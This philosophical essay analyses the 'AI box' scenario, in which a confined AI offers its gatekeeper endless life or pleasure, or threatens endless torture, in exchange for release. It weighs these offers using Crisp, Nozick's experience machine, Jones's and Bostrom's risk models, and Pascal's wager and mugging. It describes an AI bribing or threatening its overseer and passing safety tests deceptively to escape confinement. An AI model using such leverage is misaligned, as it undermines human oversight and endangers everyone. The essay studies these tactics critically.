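An AI could avoid this problem by offering pleasure that never grows dull. The philosopher Roger Crisp (1997) tests whether such pleasure can make up in length for what it lacks in other ways. He imagines a soul in heaven choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who wrote wonderful music, was cheerful and popular, and died at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster, which has only mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The angel in charge will make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes, and the oyster will enjoy its ten millionth bask as much as its first.

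Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Suppose Haydn's life is on average 1,000 times as pleasant as the oyster's. His 77 years are worth 77,000 oyster years, so the soul would do better with 77,001 years as an oyster. Many people think no oyster life, however long, would be better than Haydn's. Others accept the result, as does the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*.

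John Stuart Mill tried to accommodate the majority view. He held that some pleasures are of such high quality that people who know both kinds would not give them up for any amount of the lower kind. Crisp shows that this test does not sort pleasures into two fixed classes, because the same pleasure can be higher in one comparison and lower in another. Crisp would prefer the taste of a particular café's cappuccino to any amount of scratching an itch, but would not give up the pleasure of reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino.

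Philosophers also challenge Mill's view with a chain of small steps. The chain starts with Haydn's 77 years, and each step makes the pleasure 1% milder but doubles its length, which looks like an improvement. After 688 steps the pleasure is less than a thousandth as intense as Haydn's, roughly the oyster's level, and lasts for an unimaginably long time. Anyone who still prefers to be Haydn has to say either that one of the steps was a mistake, although each doubled the time for a barely noticeable loss, or that a series of improvements can leave someone worse off. Both claims are uncomfortable, but perhaps less so than choosing the oyster.

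Even if Mill is right, his view gives a reason to refuse only an offer of lower pleasures. The AI could promise an endless supply of higher ones instead, though it would have to fake an audience for those that need one, such as Haydn's success and popularity.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would accept that kind of fake. His experience machine gives its user any experiences she wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain. In a 1989 version, she plugs in for life and forgets having done so. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, implies that everyone should plug in for her own sake. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and philosophers long took this as close to a refutation of hedonism.

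Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that 66 of 79 students preferred reality to life in the machine. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that were beside the point because they rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

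A more serious doubt is that people may refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If so, someone already in the machine should want to stay there. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by telling participants that their lives so far had been simulated and asking whether they wanted to leave. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking participants what would be best for a stranger himself, Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland then changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy.

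| Experiment | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's machine or one's present life | 16% |
| De Brigard, as Rowland reports | Stay in the machine or wake in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, as Rowland reports | Stay in the machine or wake as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with a far more enjoyable life in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equally happy lives | 10% |

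The Monaco result is better evidence of status quo bias than the 87% that writers often cite as proof. Half the Monaco participants turned down a pleasant real life to stay where they were, while the 87% comes from a question that only 24 people answered and in which the alternative was prison. Even so, *Experience machine experiments* recounts Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep the relationships they already have, which may be quite rational. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still thinks status quo bias distorts the answers, and adds that risk aversion may too.

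Rowland's result is the most useful for O1. When the machine offered no extra pleasure, 73 of 81 participants chose reality, so most of them seem to value it for its own sake. The form had no box for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a grave flaw, but Rowland asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. Together with the prison and Monaco results, this suggests that many people value contact with reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, also compared the machine with a pill that brings pleasure without replacing the world the user perceives. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill.

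So unreality probably makes the AI's reward less valuable, but not worthless. The reduction should be larger for pleasure alone, because Nozick's machine at least supplies the experience of friendship and work. None of these participants had to destroy the real world to plug in. Many of Nozick's reasons for staying outside the machine concern what a person can do and be in the real world, and the gatekeeper would lose most of that even if the AI didn't put her in a tank.

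### Three ways to count the years

Even if every year of the reward is good, its total value depends on how she counts years.

| Method | How a later year counts | Value of endless life |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | The same as any other | No limit |
| Discounting | Less, the further off it is | Finite, if the weights fall fast enough |
| Bounded utility | Less, the more she has already had | Never above a ceiling |

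One simple argument for plain addition is that if a happy year is good in itself, earlier happy years do not make it any less good. The podcast Mortality Matters finds a hint in Fischer's work on repeatable pleasures that repetition cannot use up the value of something good in itself. But anyone who adds up value this way should also choose the oyster's life.

Discounting gives a year less weight the later it comes. Let the rate be *r* a year, so that a year of life *t* years from now counts as e^(−*rt*) of a present year. The next *T* years are then worth (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r* present years. At 2% a year:

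- Endless life: 1 / 0.02 = 50
- 40 more years: (1 − e^(−0.8)) / 0.02 ≈ 27.5

Living forever is therefore worth less than twice as much as the rest of an ordinary life. The AI's reward adds 22.5 years, in present value, to what she would have had anyway. This result is sensitive to the discount rate.

| Yearly rate | Endless life | 40 more years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 39.2 | 25.5 |
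| 0.5% | 200 | 36.3 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 33.0 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 50 | 27.5 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 20 | 17.3 | 1.2 |

At any of these rates, a little concern for strangers is again enough for her to refuse. If she also discounts their years at 2%, and release kills 8 billion people who each have 40 years left, they lose 8 × 10⁹ × 27.5 = 2.2 × 10¹¹ present years. The break-even weight on a stranger's year is then 22.5 / (2.2 × 10¹¹), or about one ten-billionth, so she should refuse if she values a stranger's year more than about three thousandths of a second of her own life.

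Whether she should discount her own future at all is a separate question. One good reason to do so is that she may not live to enjoy it, but the AI's guarantee removes that risk. Another, which Parfit argued for, is that she will share little with her later self, though nothing suggests that what they share shrinks by a steady 2% a year. That leaves a bare preference for sooner over later, which many people have. But Crisp notes that nearness in time makes no difference to how much a pleasure contributes to someone's welfare, and Meghan Sullivan and Preston Greene have argued that such biases are irrational. At 2% a year, one hour of agony tonight counts the same as about 22,000 hours of it in 500 years' time. A gatekeeper who discounts at that rate should accept two years of agony 500 years from now to avoid an hour of it tonight, a choice she would probably regret bitterly when the time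 came.

Some kinds of discounting do not keep the total finite. If a year *t* years away counts as 1 / (1 + 0.02*t*), its weight falls by about 2% a year at first, then more and more slowly. Forty years are worth about 29 present years, a million years about 495, and the total grows without limit. People's actual preferences may not follow any single curve. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, studied how people weigh painful events in their own past and future, and found that individuals differed greatly in what they preferred and in how far they would trade it off.

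Bounded utility is a scale of value with a ceiling and a floor that no outcome, however long or intense, can pass. Suppose that *T* more good years are worth *T* / (*T* + 200), with the ceiling at 1. Forty years, an ordinary remaining lifespan, score 0.17, a thousand years 0.83 and a million years 0.9998. Endless life scores 1, six times as much as the forty years. O1 then depends on whether the gatekeeper would give up the world for a gain of 0.83. If the world matters more to her than that, making the reward longer cannot change her answer. The thousandth year counts for less than the first because 999 good years came before it, whereas discounting would count it for less merely because it comes late.

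The weakness is that nobody knows where her ceiling is, and the 200 in the formula is arbitrary. She would also have to be almost indifferent between a million good years and an eternity of them. If Williams's argument is even partly right, that is easier to believe, because a person whose projects have mostly run out has little left to gain. A ceiling also avoids the problems of infinite expected utility, but that isn't evidence that her values have one.

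### Whether endless torture is the mirror image

On Bentham's scale, a pain cancels out an equal pleasure. In Crisp's example, if a minute of drinking whisky is worth one unit and a minute of embarrassment is worth minus one, a minute of each leaves the drinker where she started. Endless torture would then be as bad as equally intense endless pleasure is good. There are several reasons to think the torture is worse.

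The worst pains may be more intense than the best pleasures. Arthur Schopenhauer told anyone who doubted this to compare the feelings of an animal that is eating another with those of the animal being eaten. Many people would demand hundreds of hours of bliss to make up for an hour of the worst torture, and some would refuse any amount. This ratio matters a great deal if the gatekeeper discounts the future or has bounded utilities, but it makes no difference under plain addition, because the totals for endless bliss and endless torture are both infinite.

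Endless pleasure is also open to objections that barely apply to torture. Simulated pain hurts as much as real pain, though a fake friendship may be worth less than a real one. Boredom may spoil a long life, but a person can suffer without any categorical desires (desires that give them a reason to go on living). Michael Cholbi has argued that if goods are exhaustible, bads should be too, so an immortal life might eventually stop being bad. That is plausible for grief or disappointment, which depend on caring about something, but physical agony doesn't depend on that. An AI that could keep pleasure from fading could presumably do the same for pain.

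Even a complete change of character seems to be less of a comfort to someone facing torture. In a 1970 essay, Williams himself imagined someone who learns that he will be tortured tomorrow, but will first lose all his memories and acquire someone else's. Williams thought this person would still fear the torture, and would also fear the loss of his own mind. That fits badly with M4. If the gatekeeper can reasonably dread the pain of a survivor who is nothing like her, it is hard to see why she could not also look forward to that survivor's pleasure. Perhaps people are less discriminating in what they fear than in what they hope for, in which case the fear may be mistaken.

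T1, the premise that the punishment would be worse for her than release, is therefore safer than O1, but it doesn't imply that the punishment outweighs everyone else's deaths. Suppose she discounts at 2% and counts a year of torture as 100 times as bad as a normal year is good. Endless torture is then worth −5,000 present years, and she also loses the 27.5 present years she would have lived if spared. Against 8 billion deaths, she breaks even if she values a stranger's year at about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ of her own, or seven tenths of a second. If she adds up the years without discounting, the torture outweighs any finite number of deaths.

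A floor under her utilities would avoid that result, but it is harder to accept than a ceiling. Someone who has had a million good years might not much mind if they ended. With a floor, someone facing a million years of torture should be almost indifferent to whether it then stops or goes on forever.

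## How much risk to the world a longer life could justify

The break-even weights in the earlier sections apply if release is certain to kill everyone else. If the chance of that is only 1%, the expected loss is a hundredth as large. A gatekeeper who stands to gain a million years should then refuse if she values a stranger's year at more than about 2¾ hours of her own, rather than 99 seconds. Her decision now also depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is higher than the prize could justify.

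In 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named this second quantity the "Faust parameter". In *Should GPT exist?*, he defines a person's Faust parameter as "the maximum probability they'd accept of an existential catastrophe" so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. These questions include how gravity fits with quantum theory and why anything exists at all. He put his own parameter at perhaps 0.02, and added that he wouldn't want the answers if humanity were going to be wiped out immediately afterwards.

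Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's forecast of an AI catastrophe. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said so, since the parameter is the risk he would accept rather than the risk he expects. Confusingly, he then also estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

The same question can be asked about any prize. Give the catastrophe a utility of 0, and let *p* be its probability. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*) × U(success) is more than U(no gamble), so the highest acceptable risk is

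*p*\* = 1 − U(no gamble) / U(success)

On this formula, Aaronson's 0.02 implies that he values a future with the answers about 2% more than one without them. A long life might add far more value than that. Two recent models, by an economist and a philosopher, try to estimate how much risk such a life could justify.

### Jones on riches and longer life

The economist Charles Jones weighs the wealth that AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. In the simpler of the two models that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, society chooses to run an advanced AI for *T* years. (The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version of the paper in 2024.) Each year of use raises everyone's consumption, meaning what they spend on goods and services, by a rate *g*, and carries a risk *δ* of extinction:

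- Consumption per person: *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*)
- Probability of survival: e^(−*δT*)
- Expected utility: e^(−*δT*) × *N* × *u*(*c*) / *ρ*

Here *N* is the population, *u*(*c*) is one person's utility per year and *ρ* is the discount rate. Society should keep going until

*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

*v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, because US estimates value a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a year. If *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, another year of AI adds 10% of a year's consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so it is worth continuing. If *δ* is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at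 once. Jones says he made up both values of *δ*.

As people become richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further riches, so *v*(*c*) rises. How fast it rises depends on a number *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* if *γ* = 1

If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If *γ* is 2, utility is *ū* − 1/*c*, which never rises above *ū* however rich people get. Setting today's consumption at 1 and today's *v* at 6, and letting the AI run until *v* reaches 10, gives very different answers:

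- *γ* = 1: 6 + ln *c* = 10, so *c* ≈ 55. This takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction.
- *γ* = 2: 7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* ≈ 1.57. This takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.

With *γ* at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a ceiling on utility, they should stop after becoming 57% richer, because they already have most of the benefit money can bring. Poorer people have more to gain. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and so would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

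Jones's richer model adds longer life. The extinction risk now comes once, when society adopts the AI, and in return the AI may reduce the yearly death rate *m* as well as speeding up growth. Total welfare is

U(*g*, *m*) = *N*₀ × [ *ū* / (*ρ* − *b* + *m*) + (*c*₀^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*)) / (*ρ* − *b* + *m* + (*γ* − 1)*g*) ]

where *b* is the birth rate and *N*₀ the starting population. Jones sets *ρ* − *b* at 1%. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and the death rate is 1%, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. With *γ* = 2, *ū* = 7 and *c*₀ = 1, welfare per person comes to:

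- No AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7
- 10% growth and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458.0

The acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, for the growth alone, and 1 − 325/458.0, or 29%, if people also live to 200 on average. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite riches | Infinite riches, half the deaths |
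|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, infinite riches justify barely more risk than fast growth does, but halving the death rate makes a large difference. With *γ* at 2 and growth still at 2%, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26%. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". There is a limit to how much extra consumption can add to a person's enjoyment of a year, but a longer life adds more years. His formula puts no limit on the total value of those years, so someone who thinks later years are worth less should accept less risk.

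Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers *ρ* − *b* to −0.45%, which gives future people much more weight. With *γ* at 2 and infinite riches, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

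The population *N* cancels out of both models because the number of people who would die in a catastrophe and the number who would enjoy the benefits both grow in proportion to it. Jones acknowledges a related weakness. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than his tables allow.

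### Bostrom's 97%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much higher figure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This surprised some of his readers, because his earlier work had helped persuade many people that preventing human extinction should be a priority. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which others had compared it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

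He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their yearly risk of death would be about 0.07%, and they could expect to live another 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

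This is the formula for *p*\* with years of life in place of utility. The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, for instance because ageing proved incurable, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom then adds a discount rate. If someone faces a constant yearly risk of death *m* and discounts at a rate *ρ*, her expected future is worth 1 / (*m* + *ρ*) present years. At 3% a year:

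- Without superintelligence: 1 / (0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2
- With it: 1 / (0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6

The limit falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. If life afterwards is also twice as good, the 32.6 becomes 65.1 and the limit rises to 72%.

He also allows for each extra year being worth less than the one before, noting that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die at once. Drawing on studies in health economics, he raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, which lowers the 72% to 61%. This is still generous about how much risk people would accept. Someone with this utility function would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining life (1 − 0.5^0.74 ≈ 0.40), which many people would surely refuse too.

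The largest change comes from letting people wait. All the limits so far assume a choice between launching now and never launching. Suppose instead that safety research reduces the initial risk *p*₀ continuously at a rate *r*, and that the yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. Without discounting, the best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

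or immediately if this is negative. It is therefore best to launch at once only when the risk is below (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

| Yearly fall in risk | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years reduces a 50% risk to about 19%. After that, the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety. So the 97% limit holds only if waiting would not make the launch safer.

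Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can test the finished system before releasing it widely. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before release is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. He advises developers to build the system quickly but hesitate before deploying it.

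### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's calculations cover only people who already exist, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. They also leave out simulation theory, infinite ethics and non-causal decision theories, all of which he considers relevant. In the web forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could drive development underground or become permanent.

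The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls these limits a "deniability clause". If critics attack the paper as reckless, he says, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating where one perspective leads, although he chose to publish that perspective first. This criticizes Bostrom's priorities but doesn't show that his calculations are wrong. Häggström is right that future people matter, however, and including them could change the result enormously, depending on what they would gain. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, and that a successful launch would give today's people 1,400 years and make no difference to anyone born later. If everyone's years count equally, the highest acceptable risk would be about 0.14%. If later generations also lived for 1,400 years, it would be back near the original figure.

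Häggström's second objection is that few people have the preferences in Bostrom's model. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection. He accepts that people may care about their grandchildren or future generations, and that they may misjudge their own interests. He argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people who want a delay for the sake of the young are balanced by young people who want to save the old.

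Self-interest probably doesn't explain the answer Häggström imagines most people would give. Someone who refused even a 1% risk of death for 1,400 years of life, purely for her own sake, would have to value the extra 1,360 years at less than about a hundredth of the 40 she already expects. Most people probably value them more than that, since patients accept operations with a higher risk for a few more years. They are more likely to be objecting to a gamble with everyone else's lives, which Jones's planner doesn't distinguish from a gamble with one's own. But Häggström is guessing, and nobody knows what most people would answer until they are asked.

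He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. This is his strongest point, because people would disagree even if they were all selfish. At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's formula puts the highest acceptable risk at 76% for someone who expects to live ten more years and 34% for someone who expects sixty. A launch with a 50% risk would be worth it only for the first person. Bostrom describes these conflicts at length and notes that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have least to lose. But that doesn't explain why they, or anyone else, may decide for the rest.

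### When only the gatekeeper stands to gain

In both models, everyone who might die also stands to gain, but in the gatekeeper's bargain only she gets the reward, while everyone else in the world takes the risk of being killed.

Suppose that the AI offers her 1,400 years in place of 40, that it would keep its word, and that release has a probability *p* of killing everyone, including her. If the world survives, the other 8 billion people live out the 40 years they would have had anyway. Let *w* again be the value to her of a year of a stranger's life, measured in years of her own. Accepting is worthwhile if her expected gain exceeds the expected loss to others:

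(1 − *p*) × 1,400 − 40 > *w* × *p* × 3.2 × 10¹¹

which means that

*p* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *w* × 3.2 × 10¹¹)

If everyone received the 1,400 years, each stranger would face exactly the same gamble as she does, and *w* would cancel out.

| Her own time per stranger's year | Highest acceptable risk if all gain | If only she gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 0.03 seconds | 97% | 79% |
| 0.3 seconds | 97% | 30% |
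| 32 seconds | 97% | 0.4% |
| 9 hours | 97% | 1 in 235,000 |
| One year | 97% | 1 in 235 million |

Bostrom's 97% therefore supports the gatekeeper only if she cares about nobody else. The same goes for Aaronson's 2%. He would accept that risk so that everyone could learn the answers, but he doesn't suggest that he would accept it to learn them alone.

Jones's conclusion about riches does apply to a single person. His formula describes her as well as it describes a society if births are left out and her personal discount rate is 1%. If her *γ* is 2 and the catastrophe would kill her too, infinite wealth in a life of ordinary length justifies a risk of at most 7%, even if she is completely selfish. Release would probably end the world, so she should refuse to free the AI for wealth alone. If the reward also halved her risk of death, the limit would rise only to about 30%, though a much longer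 life, a lower discount rate or a smaller *γ* could raise it above 50%.

In the models, self-interest restrains people because they would die in the catastrophe too. That reason for caution disappears if the AI can keep the gatekeeper alive after destroying everything else. A selfish gatekeeper who expects to survive has only the loss of her world to weigh against the reward, and may accept any level of risk. Her *w* then matters even more, because it is the main thing left that could make her refuse.

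The argument for waiting also applies here, and is stronger. Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good when a system is finished but not yet deployed, as a confined AI is. In his model, waiting is harmful because people all over the world keep dying of old age, but this AI has offered to save only the gatekeeper. Everyone else loses nothing if she waits forever, provided that the AI stays confined. But testing may help her less than it helps Bostrom's developers. In his model, a system with a 50% risk of causing a catastrophe fails half its safety tests, whereas an AI that is trying to get released has a reason to pass them.

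The AI could fix much of what is wrong with its offer by promising the long life to everyone. The gatekeeper's concern for people now alive would then no longer count against release, and she would face something close to Bostrom's original problem. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, she should accept if she weighs all future years equally and waiting would not reduce the risk, but refuse if she discounts future years at 3%. Häggström's demand for consent would still apply, because she would be risking the lives of 8 billion people who had not been asked.

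## Infinite stakes and very small probabilities

The limits in the last section assume that the AI keeps its word. A gatekeeper who thinks the AI is almost certainly lying would normally refuse, because a tiny chance of a long life is worth very little. But if the reward is infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it has infinite expected value, which seems to outweigh anything finite she could lose.

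### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used this reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue that everyone should try to believe in God. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reduces his argument to three premises:

- (P1) Rationality requires people to give God's existence a probability above zero.
- (P2) Wagering for God, which means living in a way that fosters belief, brings infinite utility if God exists. Every other outcome has a finite utility.
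- (P3) Rationality requires people to choose the act with the highest expected utility.
- So rationality requires them to wager for God.

The AI's offer has the same structure. Suppose again that the gatekeeper gives the loss of the world a utility of −100.

| | The AI would pay | The AI is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Release | ∞ | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the AI would keep its promise of immortality, release has an expected utility of *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × (−100) = ∞, however small *p* is. The threat works the same way, except that refusing has an expected utility of −∞. Pascal probably didn't think damnation was infinitely bad. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, quote him as writing that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect.

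The gatekeeper could avoid an infinite expected value by setting *p* at exactly zero, since zero times infinity is zero in this arithmetic. But that would require complete certainty that the AI is lying, which no evidence she could gather would justify.

Hájek grants all three premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering only if a lottery ticket wins. Even someone who goes for a beer instead has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer is worth infinity too. Every act therefore has the same expected utility, and the argument gives no reason to choose wagering for God over any other act.

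Refusing the AI has infinite expected utility for the same reason. The gatekeeper might change her mind next week, or the AI might get out some other way and reward her anyway. She might also get an endless reward from something else, such as the "supreme pleasure machines" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, which reward people whatever they believe. The threat has the same problem, because an AI that threatens torture might torture her even if she releases it, so both choices have an expected utility of −∞. If she assigns some probability to both the reward and the torture, her expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

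A defender of the wager can add George Schlesinger's tie-breaker: when several acts have infinite expected utility, people should choose the one most likely to win the prize. This seems sensible, since anyone would prefer a 90% chance of endless happiness to a 10% chance. Paul Bartha gets a similar result in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* by replacing infinite utilities with ratios, so that different chances of an infinite good no longer count as equal. Hájek finds Schlesinger's principle plausible at first sight but notes that Pascal never used it, so the original argument is still invalid.

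With the tie-breaker, the AI's argument works only if releasing it gives her the best chance of an endless reward. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI would keep its promise, and a 1 in 500 chance that, if the world survives, people will discover how to live forever in her lifetime. She should then refuse, and the AI cannot change that by promising more. But if the AI gave her even a slightly better chance than staying in the surviving world, she should destroy the world for that small difference in probability. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to doubt that any reward has infinite utility for them.

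Another reason to doubt P3 is that the usual argument for it doesn't cover infinite utilities. The argument is that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is continuity. If she prefers endless life to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, continuity requires some probability at which a chance of endless life is exactly as good to her as the dollar. But if endless life has infinite utility, any chance above zero is better than the dollar and a chance of zero is worse, so there is no such probability. A gatekeeper who treats the reward as infinite therefore needs some other reason to accept P3.

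### The devil's offer

Reasoning with infinite rewards also leads to strange conclusions about when to act. Futility Closet's *The Devil’s Game* (2012) retells a puzzle that Edward Gracely published in 1988. Ms. C is in hell, and the devil lets her play a game once, on any day she likes. If she wins she goes to heaven, and if she loses she stays in hell for ever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second and *n* / (*n* + 1) on day *n*.

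After a year, her chance is about 99.7%, and waiting another day adds only about 0.000007 to that probability. But that tiny fraction of an infinite good is infinite, while one more day in hell is only finitely bad, so she should wait. The same reasoning applies every day after that, so she never plays and stays in hell for ever.

The puzzle disappears if heaven has a finite value. Suppose she values getting out of hell a million times as much as avoiding one more day there. The better odds she gets by waiting from day *n* to day *n* + 1 are then worth 1,000,000 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) days of torment, which first falls below 1 on day 999. She should play that day, after about 2.7 years, with a 99.9% chance of winning.

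*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) analyses puzzles of the same kind without giving up infinite or unbounded values. In one, God repeatedly offers a man in purgatory two later days in heaven for each extra day he spends in hell first. He always accepts, so he never leaves hell. His mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will take. Likewise, if Ms. C knows she will always find a reason to wait, putting the game off for a day gains her nothing, and she should play now. If she can bind herself to a date, no date is best, but any date is better than never playing. *Deciding and time* (2014) applies this analysis to Gracely's puzzle in detail.

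The gatekeeper's position is similar if she can keep testing the AI. Because the reward is endless, another week of tests is worthwhile if it improves her chance of receiving the reward even slightly. But unlike Ms. C, she may die while she waits. If her risk of dying each week is 1 in 25,000, she should keep testing until another week would improve her chance by less than about that amount. So even if the reward is infinite, that may be a reason to delay release for years.

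### Pascal's mugging

The AI can avoid all these problems by promising something finite. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal could have done the same. Pascal has a finite number of readers, so one of them gives God's existence the lowest positive probability, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even that reader.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned this into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. This Pascal values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, and neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is 1 chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

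10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 expected happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky had invented the problem two years earlier, and in his version the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that nothing in the story is infinite, so the paradoxes of infinity can't be the cause of the problem.

The gatekeeper has more to lose than a wallet, but that makes little difference. Suppose she values a stranger's year as much as her own, so that the deaths of 8 billion people count as a loss of 3.2 × 10¹¹ years. If her credence in the AI's promise is also 1 in 10 quadrillion, the AI needs to offer her more than 3.2 × 10²⁷ years, which is as easy to promise as a smaller number.

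Hájek and Jackson add that, by the same arithmetic, Pascal should keep giving his wallet away even if no mugger approaches him, because any stranger might have magic powers and might reward an unexpected gift. By the same reasoning, the gatekeeper should consider releasing an AI that has never promised her anything.

### How quickly belief should fall

Bostrom's Pascal is wrong to state his credence before he hears the size of the promise. He should find a promise of a quadrillion days harder to believe than a promise of ten, and whether he should accept the offer depends on how much harder.

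Let *p*(*N*) be the gatekeeper's credence that the AI would carry out a threat to torture her for *N* years. If she refuses, the expected length of her torture is *N* × *p*(*N*) years. Suppose her credence is 1% for a threat of one year, and consider three ways it could fall as the threat gets longer.

| Length of the threat | Credence falls as 1/√*N* | As 1/*N* | As 1/*N*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01 expected years | 0.01 | 0.01 |
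| 10,000 years | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 100 million years | 100 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
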